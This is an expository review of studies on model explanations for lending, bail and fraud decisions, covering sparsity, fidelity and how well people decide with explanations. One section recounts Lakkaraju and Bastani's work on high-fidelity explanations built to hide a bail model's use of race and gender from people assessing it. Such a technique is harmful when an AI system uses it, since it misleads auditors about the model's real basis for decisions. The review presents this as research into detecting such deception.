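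The limit of four makes more sense for helping applicants see what to fix than for detecting discrimination. An applicant can only work on a few things, but someone looking for discrimination may need to see a small, steady contribution like the postcode's, which a short list omits.

The figure of four reasons is also guidance rather than a cap. The CFPB requires a lender using a credit scoring system to disclose every factor that was a principal reason for its decision, and the reasons must accurately describe what the lender considered. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, for example, the lender has to disclose it even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Faithfulness therefore takes priority over plausibility and, in principle, over brevity.

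But the lender need not explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." An applicant who reads "length of residence" might notice that the lender has the wrong date for his move, but he wouldn't learn how much the date mattered or whether correcting it would change the outcome.

The rules give lenders some freedom in how they select the reasons. One acceptable method picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Another uses the average of all applicants. If most applicants have moved recently, the average score for address will be low, and a recent move will look less unusual by the second method than it might by the first. The choice of comparison group can therefore affect whether the address is listed as a reason.

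In the invented loan, only three features count against the applicant, so a notice with four reasons has room for all of them. The limit starts to matter in a slightly larger model, with two more features at −0.7 each and a strength worth +1.4. The total is still −0.5, and correcting the address still turns the decline into an approval, but the address is now the fifth-largest reason against the applicant. If the lender ranks the reasons by size and stops at four, he receives four accurate reasons but never learns that a phone call to correct his address would have got him the loan. Whether the fifth reason counts as a principal one is a legal question, and the selection methods that the CFPB describes don't test which factors would have reversed the decision.

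Sometimes a single reason is enough. Some lenders automatically decline applicants because of one factor, such as having declared bankruptcy, and the CFPB then requires them to disclose that specific factor. This short explanation is complete because no other feature affected the decision.

### Leaving out the features people object to

An explanation can also leave out the features that would have made its reader reject the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this in *How do I fool you?* with law students and a bail model, which predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released before trial.

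Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 students, who all knew at least something about how bail works, and showed them the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants from US state courts. The students named race and gender as the features that a model should least be allowed to use. They most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then deliberately built a model that was unacceptable by these standards. It used race and gender, did not use either of the features the students most wanted, and was right in 83% of test cases.

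The model was a set of readable if-then rules, so Lakkaraju and Bastani could show the model itself to one group and explanations of it to three others. The explanations were also sets of rules, written to reproduce the model's outputs. They had almost equal fidelity, which here means the share of cases in which an explanation gave the same output as the model.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw one randomly assigned version and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

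| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the 18-point gap between explanations 1 and 3 could easily be due to chance. The gap between 10% and 70% or more is much less likely to be. In their written reasons, the students also mostly cited whether race and gender appeared. They had all been warned that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but the warning evidently didn't stop them from judging this way.

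The misleading explanations could match the model because features are correlated. If other details about a defendant together indicate race, rules that use those details can reproduce the outputs of a model that uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this can happen even at perfect fidelity. In their example, two features always take the same value, so an explanation that uses the harmless one agrees on every case with a model that uses the objectionable one. Fidelity measures agreement on outputs, so it can be perfect even when the explanation is wrong about which features the model relies on.

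In the experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately left race and gender out of two of the explanations rather than varying the number of features. But the program that wrote the rules also optimised formal measures of interpretability, including a small number of conditions, so a preference for short rules did not prevent the deception. Optimising for sparsity could probably cause a similar omission by accident. When two features carry nearly the same information, a method designed to use few features may drop one of them, and limiting the number of features does not ensure that it keeps the one an auditor needs to see.

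These students were deciding whether to deploy a model, which is closer to an auditor's task than a loan officer's, and their answers had no real consequences. The study counted the model as untrustworthy because students who saw its rules rejected it, so the standard for a wrong decision also came from students. That standard is reasonable for a study of misleading explanations, since nearly everyone who saw explanation 3 accepted a model that other students rejected after reading its rules.

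Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool that let them explore different explanations of the same model. Such a tool lets a user ask how the model treats defendants of different races, then shows rules organised by race. One of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that the tool works, but the result fits the loan example, where the officer also needed a way to see a feature that the short list left out.

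## Do people understand and judge better with fewer features?

In controlled experiments, people predict a model's output better when the model uses few features and they can see its formula. They also work through shorter explanations faster. There is much less evidence that they then make better decisions. Nearly all of these experiments used laypeople from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

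Predicting a model and judging well are different tasks, so a person can improve at one without improving at the other. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave some of their participants a model of New York apartment prices that anyone could work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

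For an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives $1,516,000. Someone who understands the model will predict about $1.5 million and get a perfect score on simulatability. But a loan officer needs to understand apartments well enough to doubt that two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the value of a one-bedroom apartment, and to estimate a lower price.

### Two features or eight

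Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. The researchers picked apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so nearly all differences between the four groups had to come from how the model looked.

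Participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were by far the best at guessing its predictions. Their advantage over the other three groups was about 0.9 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. The advantage was about 1.0 standard deviations in a second experiment, which had 750 participants and used prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country.

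People who could see the two-feature model did not follow it more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, even on ordinary apartments. In each of the first three experiments, the two groups strayed from their model's predictions by nearly the same amount, with a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations. Copying the model would have helped on ordinary apartments, because people's own estimates there were less accurate on average than its predictions. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

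The same data contain some evidence for showing fewer coefficients. People who saw all eight were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them, and made the largest pricing errors on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in each of the first two experiments. For a designer who shows people a formula, two coefficients are probably better than eight. The number of coefficients may not be the whole reason, because the eight-feature formula also had a negative coefficient on the total number of rooms, which could have confused people in the same way as the negative coefficient on weight in the model of children's ages.

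Every group saw all eight facts about each apartment, while the number of features the model used varied. The study therefore compares a sparse model with a fuller one and does not show whether a loan officer would decide better with a shortened list of reasons. People with the two-feature model could also see exactly what it ignored, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this made some of them think it was too simple.

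### Why visible coefficients made errors harder to correct

The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the models' predictions for them were far too high. One, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People without a model priced it more accurately than people who had one.

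The researchers invented the other, three-bathroom apartment, so it has no true price. But both models priced it at about $1.5 million, which lets us compare all the groups. People who could see the coefficients gave answers closer to that price than people who couldn't. The gap in the first experiment was modest, roughly $37,000 if the paper's variance table is in millions of dollars, like the answer scale.

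All four experiments used this apartment. The table shows how much closer people stayed to the model's price when they saw the coefficients. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

| Experiment | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 2 | Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 | <0.001 |
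| 3 | Own estimates before meeting the model | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4, no warning | No guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 | <0.001 |
| 4, with warning | Message about the unusual layout | 0.00 | 0.996 |

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before learning there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. With this procedure, showing the coefficients no longer did harm.

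Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two possible explanations. One was information overload, since people busy with the coefficients might not notice the odd layout. The other was anchoring, in which a number already in mind pulls later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people gave their own price while looking at their guess of the model's prediction, and those who could work out the formula had guessed high. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who could see the two-feature model's formula gave first estimates closer to its predictions before seeing those predictions, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier examples.

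The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between the two explanations. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, so no earlier guess could anchor them. Everyone had the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and half of the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, the harm from showing the coefficients returned. With it, estimates fell further below the model's price whether the coefficients were visible or hidden, and the difference between those two groups disappeared.

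The result was less clear for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The warning message reduced the harmful effect from about 0.35 standard deviations to 0.16, which was no longer statistically significant but may not be zero.

The researchers interpret this as support for information overload. If they are right, very little information is enough to overload people, because the formula in the fourth experiment had only two coefficients. Alternatively, people who can check the arithmetic may take correct arithmetic as a sign that the price is right. Either way, using the sparsest model in the study did not protect people from its mistakes.

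Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made better use of the visible coefficients than their participants did. They saw that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom and designed apartments that would make it fail. A developer with time to look for errors could use a formula the same way. For people making decisions, the researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking for the person's own estimate first, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. The loan officer at the bank could write down her own assessment before seeing the recommendation.

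### How much can an explanation leave out?

Rationales allow a more direct test of length, because a researcher can hide the rest of the text. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, built a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and extracts a rationale of any chosen length. They took 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly and cut each down to between 10% and 50% of its words. For comparison, they made random selections of the same lengths. The 110 workers saw only the selected words and guessed whether the whole review was positive or negative. No worker saw the same review twice.

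When shown 10% of the text, people guessed correctly 61% of the time from the model's rationales and 63% of the time from random words. The two-point gap is too small to show that the rationales were worse, and the paper's significance test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. But the shortest rationales gave people no advantage over random words.

In Shen and colleagues' study, people identified negative reviews better with longer rationales, up to about 40% of the text. The F1 score for negative reviews, which combines how many of them people found with how often they were right when they answered "negative", rose from 0.61 with 10% of the text to 0.75 with 30% and 0.80 with 40%, then slipped to 0.78 with 50%. With random words, it was 0.70 at both 40% and 50%. The researchers conclude that the benefit starts to level off at around 40%, although the score for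 positive reviews was still rising slightly at 50%. Most earlier methods had kept 10–30% of the text on the same dataset.

Very short rationales fail partly because they can lose a word's context. A method that scores each word separately might keep "life-affirming" and drop the "not" before it.

The study measured how well people could guess the model's label. The model had classified every review in the study correctly, so people could score well by understanding either the model or the review, and they had no model mistakes to catch. A decision-maker would usually see the whole text with the rationale highlighted, and a short highlight may be enough for someone who can read the words around it.

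Shorter explanations save time, but how much depends on what the designer removes. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this with sets of if-then rules about aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out which meals the aliens would like or which medicines they needed. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given one, or say whether a changed input would alter the answer.

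Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each new concept added about six seconds, as much as five or six extra lines. Repeating the same conditions in several lines had no clear effect. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings (meals and medicines), but extra lines did in only one.

A loan explanation might introduce a new concept, "settled applicant", defined as someone with the same job for three years or the same address for five. Naming the concept makes the remaining rules shorter. But participants took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules named a concept and defined it separately than when the rules spelled it out each time. A feature count would treat "settled applicant" as one item, so the slower version would get the better score.

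None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which covers an earlier round of this work, also found that more complex explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on accuracy. The design partly explains this. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could take longer over a hard explanation instead of getting it wrong. They also kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. A loan officer with a queue of applications can't always take another twenty seconds, so explanations that only slowed people down in this experiment could cause errors at a bank.

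### Choosing the better model

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 participants explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and asked them to decide which would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the correct choice. The explanations showed between 1 and 19 features.

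One group received placebo explanations, bar charts with random numbers for the features' importance, and chose correctly 54.8% of the time. Real explanations did no better for two kinds of linear model, where people were right 54.2% and 50.9% of the time. People who saw attributions from SHAP, a popular method for complex models, were right 61.6% of the time. Without the placebo group, a reader might have taken 54% as evidence of a small benefit. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who had no other basis for choosing picked the model with the lower displayed error, which happened to be the right choice slightly more than half the time.

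The number of features had no detectable effect. The estimate was 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06) on the log-odds scale, which is used for yes-or-no results. The number of features could still matter. If the estimate is the change for each added feature, going from 1 feature to 19 would raise a 50% success rate to about 59%, and the interval would include anything from a 13-point drop to a 25-point rise.

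Dinu and colleagues say their result challenges the use of simulatability as a proxy for interpretability. Their participants and subject matter resembled those of the apartment study, yet fewer features gave no visible advantage when people had to choose between models instead of predicting a model's output. They acknowledge that their test was narrow, since it measured only whether novices could pick the more accurate of two models from ranked features.

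### Predictions and preferences can both mislead

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people the prediction task and the real decision with almost the same materials. A simulated AI judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was right 75% of the time. The explanations either showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

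In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation. When asked which AI they would rather use for judging fat content, 62% chose the one that showed photographs.

In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Those without AI were right 46% of the time. With the AI's recommendations, people were right 68% of the time, and adding explanations raised this to 74% overall. Of the people who saw both types of explanation, 63% now preferred the ingredient lists, and they also trusted them more.

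But the photographs were better at helping people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and 48% of the time with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, results were similar. Testing only prediction would have missed the photographs' advantage because people performed equally well with both types, and so would asking the decision-makers which type they preferred, because they chose the ingredient lists.

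Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to effort. People have to study an explanation to predict what an AI will do from it, but they can make a decision by accepting the AI's recommendation without reading the explanation. A follow-up with 11 people gives this some support. The participants made real decisions but had to think aloud, and 8 preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task.

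Only 65 people in the second experiment saw explanations, and each encountered about three AI errors with each type of explanation. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the findings are less likely to be due to chance. The study shows that two of the human tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, predicting the output and picking the better explanation, can miss a difference that matters for decisions. It does not show whether longer explanations are better or worse, because the two types differed in form rather than length.

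This also limits what studies of preferred length can show. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked 216 people in one study and 960 in another to choose between different explanations of a targeted advert or a loan decision. In five of the six situations, explanations with six features were significantly more popular than explanations with three. The exception was a refused loan for a small purchase, a laptop. The general preference for longer explanations fits the higher ratings that Förster's participants gave to counterfactuals with two or three changes. But respondents chose on behalf of a fictional customer and did not use the explanation afterwards.

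### Explanations written by language models

Language models write explanations in fluent prose instead of listing features. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations written to be more or less persuasive with the AI's prediction alone, on a census dataset and a student dataset. The type of explanation had no significant effect on people's accuracy (p = 0.44), but it affected how often they followed the AI (p = 0.03). People who read a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction.

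The experiment varied tone rather than length, so it doesn't show how much a language model should write. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) provides some evidence on quantity. In that study, people auditing a language model did better the more of its internal features they saw, although the best result theoretically possible stopped improving after three features. In the persuasion experiment, people relied on the AI more without deciding any better. If loan officers responded the same way, a readable paragraph beside each recommendation would lead them to overrule the model less often but not to make fewer bad loans.

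## Do the metrics predict what helps professionals decide?

Three linked studies tested explanations on people who review payments for fraud. The latest also compared formal metrics with people's reactions, and people found several of the best-scoring explanations confusing. None of the explanations in that study reliably made decisions more accurate, so there was no reliable improvement for a metric to predict.

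### What a fraud analyst decides

At the online retailer in the first two studies, a model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases below 500 and declines those above 617. Human analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see purchases with inconclusive scores.

For each purchase, the analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the purchase, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may phone the customer.

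If she approves a fraudulent purchase, the retailer loses the goods, the cardholder gets a refund, and the card processor adds a surcharge. Fraudsters may also learn that the retailer is an easy target. If she rejects a genuine purchase, the retailer may lose the sale and perhaps the customer. Escalating usually leads to the right answer but takes about ten minutes.

### The first fraud study

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed real purchases from this retailer. They saw the purchase data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data and score with a feature attribution from TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values, explained below, for models built from decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a case through the trees and records how each feature changes the prediction. LIME fits a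 simple linear model to the original model's outputs for similar cases.

Feedzai, a fraud-detection company that employed several of the researchers, reports in its summary of *How can I choose an explainer* that the analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. They were less accurate when they also saw the AI's score. Adding an explanation recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all.

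The set-up differed from the analysts' normal work in three ways. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, far more than analysts usually see. The analysts couldn't escalate a purchase. And the researchers measured accuracy, which gives a missed fraud on a $2,000 laptop the same weight as a wrongly rejected $20 order.

### Measuring lost money instead of accuracy

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts. It kept the real fraud rate of 15% among reviewed purchases, let the analysts escalate, and used 500 purchases per condition. It also added two placebo conditions, one showing randomly chosen features as the explanation and the other showing irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

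Their main measure was percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

regret = [(β + δλ) × R − α × F] / [(1 + λ) × L]

R is the total value of the genuine purchases that analysts rejected, F is the value of the frauds they approved, and L is the value of all the genuine purchases. The other symbols are assumptions about the business:

- λ = 3 is a customer's future worth, as a multiple of the current purchase.
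- β = 0.5 is the chance that a rejected customer doesn't complete the purchase another way.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the retailer loses the customer for good.
- α = −3 is the return on an approved fraud, again as a multiple of the purchase.

The paper prints the formula with a plus sign before α, but because α is negative, this would count missed fraud as a gain.

With these values, approving a genuine $100 purchase is worth $400 to the retailer. Rejecting it costs $80, made up of $50 for the possible lost sale and $30 for the possible lost customer. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, nearly four times as much as rejecting a genuine one.

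The measure can rank analysts differently than accuracy does. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. But if all purchases had the same value, she would lose the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue, whereas the real analysts lost about 9–12%.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time |
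|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

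The score didn't significantly reduce regret, although it raised accuracy by almost six percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from fewer rejections of genuine purchases, which are the cheaper kind of mistake. The score also saved about 28 seconds per purchase. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, each of which counts as ten minutes in the averages. Some of the rest may have come from practice, because the analysts always worked with only the data first.

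None of the explanations significantly changed regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds. The analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations, but each condition had only about 75 frauds, so a gap of 11 percentage points is about eight purchases. With three analysts and so few frauds, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

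LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret. The difference in regret could be due to chance, but it shows how the two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

The cost assumptions were partly guesswork. An earlier and longer version of the paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (2022), bases λ on customers returning an average of 2.3 times in a year. It treats losing or keeping a rejected sale as equally likely because the data could not show which was more likely. The researchers therefore tried many combinations of values, including penalties for missed fraud from one to six times the purchase, and found no significant difference in regret between the conditions under any of them.

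### Which change in the design mattered?

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that the contrast with the first study shows the importance of choosing realistic measures. But their money-based measure can't explain why the results also differ when both studies are judged by accuracy. The score lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second, and explanations improved accuracy over the score alone only in the first.

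The fraud rate is a likelier cause. Analysts used to seeing about 15% fraud would probably approve too many purchases when half are fraudulent. An explanation that makes them more suspicious could then raise their accuracy without helping them in their normal work. But the researchers changed the fraud rate, the options and the sample size together, so the two experiments don't show how much each change mattered.

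### More confidence without better decisions

The analysts liked the explanations more than their results justified. With the score alone, they said they were sure of 24% of their decisions. This rose to 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the increase for TreeSHAP was not statistically significant. They also said more often that they had enough good information when they saw explanations.

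The participants could tell real explanations from placebos. They were less confident when the explanation listed random or irrelevant features, and they rated the information much worse than when they had no explanation, even though they still had the purchase data and score. A survey would therefore have favoured the real explanations, although the participants' decisions cost the retailer about the same with either kind.

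In interviews afterwards, one analyst described checking the explanations carefully. Another said they reviewed faster by ignoring explanations that didn't make sense. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier purchases and how the highlighted features matched their team's past decisions. One suggested putting all the important information in one window to avoid scrolling. A sparsity score would not measure the added context or the better layout they asked for.

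### Eight versions of Shapley values

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares formal metrics directly with people's responses. It uses Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a model's output among its features.

*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, defines a feature's Shapley value as the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose a fraud model scores a purchase 10 with no information about it, 30 given only that the device is new, 20 given only that the address is foreign, and 70 given both. If the device comes first, it adds 20 points and the address adds 40. If the address comes first, it adds 10 and the device adds 50. The Shapley values are the averages, 35 for the device and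 25 for the address, which add up to the 60-point rise from 10 to 70.

For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S stands for each possible set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

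The difficulty is deciding what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models need a value for every feature, so the method has to fill in something, and the choice changes the attributions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight ways of doing this:

| Version | What replaces the unknown features |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros |
| Mean baseline | Average values |
| Uniform | Any values within a fixed range, all equally likely |
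| Marginal | Values taken together from the same past case |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature |
| Conditional | Values from cases that resemble this one on the known features |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a different output |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose outputs fall in a chosen range |

The joint-marginal version can combine values that never occur together, such as a new account with a ten-year purchase history. The conditional version avoids such combinations but can credit a feature just because it correlates with another.

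Computing exact values requires the model's output for every possible set of features. The largest dataset had 54 features, which can form about 18 quadrillion sets. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to estimate each version's values quickly, as a live payment system would need.

### The deletion and insertion scores

The audit measured faithfulness with two scores. For the deletion score, a program removes features one by one, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and tracks the model's uncertainty. Let H₀ be the uncertainty with all features present, Hₖ the uncertainty after removing k of them, and H_d the uncertainty after removing all d. The score is

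1 − (1/d) Σₖ (Hₖ − H₀) / (H_d − H₀)

If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the first few should make the model much less certain. Suppose there are four features, and removing them one by one brings the rise in uncertainty to 70%, 90%, 100% and 100% of its total. The score is one minus the average of these figures, so lower is better. Here the average is 90% and the score is 0.10. With a poor ranking, the figures might be 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, for a score of 0.55.

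For the insertion score, the program instead starts without the features, restores the highest-ranked ones first and measures how quickly the model becomes confident again, so a higher score is better. The audit also measured how much attributions changed after small changes to the input, and how much they differed between cases on opposite sides of the decision boundary. It measured sparsity with the L1/L2 ratio.

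### What 3,735 case reviews showed

The 37 participants made 3,735 decisions on five datasets: maternal health, German credit, income, home-equity credit and real card payments. For each case, they saw the model's score and could look up the data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence. When there was an explanation, they also said whether it was clear or confusing.

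The results for people are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no change compared with seeing no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across all explanations. Sparsity is given as an average rank, and sparser versions have lower numbers.

| Version | Sparsity rank | Deletion | Insertion | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 3.97 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
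| Mean baseline | 4.39 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 5.25 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 4.40 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 4.98 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional | 2.15 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

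No version reliably improved accuracy. The joint-marginal version had the highest odds ratio, 1.19, but the 95% interval based on its standard error is roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so it could have improved accuracy or somewhat reduced it. The conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions raised confidence the most.

The filtered conditional version was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, but people often found it confusing. Its clarity ratio of 0.68 means that if people rated 70% of all explanations as clear, they would rate about 61% of this version's explanations as clear. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the worst clarity rating. The uniform version changed least when the input changed slightly, but people also rated it as confusing. A developer who chose the version with the best score on any of these metrics would have chosen one of the three least clear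 versions. The joint-marginal version, which people found clearest, tied for the worst insertion score.

This is good evidence against using the metrics to predict clarity, but weaker evidence about decisions. The researchers tested whether a metric could predict people's clarity and confidence responses to individual cases, but not their accuracy. Since no version clearly changed accuracy, the experiment could show little about which metrics go with better decisions.

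### Did sparser explanations lower confidence?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also report that sparsity was negatively associated with confidence, which they treat as evidence against the idea that shorter explanations are easier to understand. The direction of this result is uncertain because the L1/L2 ratio falls as explanations become sparser. A negative coefficient on the ratio itself would mean that people were more confident with sparser explanations. The researchers' interpretation is right only if they reversed the scale first, and they don't say whether they did when describing the analysis.

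Of the eight versions, the three least sparse included the two with the highest average confidence (conditional and counterfactual) and the one with the lowest (uniform). The claim about confidence is therefore weak evidence for or against sparsity.

The clarity ratings are easier to interpret because the ranking shows which version is sparsest. Sparser versions tended to get lower clarity ratings, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, though with only eight versions this could be chance. The filtered conditional version may also have confused people because it compares a case with a selected group of other cases, and a reader who doesn't know which group may not understand why a feature counts as unusual.

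Everyone saw four bars, regardless of version. A sparser version had more of its weight in one or two features but didn't show fewer bars, so the audit doesn't show whether an analyst would do better with two features than with eight.

### How far the audit applies to professionals

Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, yet the paper's appendix attributes the poor clarity ratings of the filtered conditional version to professional analysts. On each dataset, at most 38% of the participants who reported their background said they knew the subject. The five analysts worked faster than the others on typical cases but were not measurably more accurate.

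The audit also brought back two simplifications that the second fraud study had removed. Participants couldn't escalate a case, and the researchers measured accuracy without weighing the costs of the two kinds of error, so the null result doesn't show whether explanations would have saved or lost money.

The networks also estimated some versions much more accurately than others. Their top feature matched that of a slower, more precise calculation 90% of the time for the zero baseline, 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. The last two raised confidence the most, so people were most confident with the explanations that were most often wrong about the top feature. The uneven accuracy also means that differences between versions may partly reflect how well the networks estimated them, although the researchers used the networks to rule out such technical differences.

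Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. The company would probably prefer to find that explanations help, so the affiliation is not a strong reason to doubt the null result. But the choice of methods suits its business, since the researchers left out versions too slow for live payments. They also caution that results may differ for images and text, since they used tabular data.

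### Is this automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a severe risk of this bias, because confidence rose without an improvement in accuracy.

That is worrying but indirect evidence, because a person can feel surer of a decision she would have made anyway. A direct test would compare how often people accept the model's wrong recommendations with and without an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues came closer to this by counting correct answers on the food photographs that their simulated AI got wrong.

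The audit shows that people were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth. They may have been following the model, or those cases may have been hard for everyone. Because this is an overall pattern, it also doesn't show that explanations made people follow bad scores more often.

In the second fraud study, analysts could escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, a choice that should depend on how confident they are. When they first got the model's score, they said they were sure twice as often and escalated less than half as many purchases. When they also got explanations, their stated confidence rose again, but they did not escalate significantly less. At least for these three analysts, the extra confidence from explanations seems to have had little effect on what they did.

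### Evidence from other work

The fraud studies fit a wider pattern in experiments on people working with AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and the losses were in decision-making tasks. This is a demanding comparison, because people can improve with AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. It also measures the effect of combining people with AI, not the effect of adding an explanation to a recommendation.

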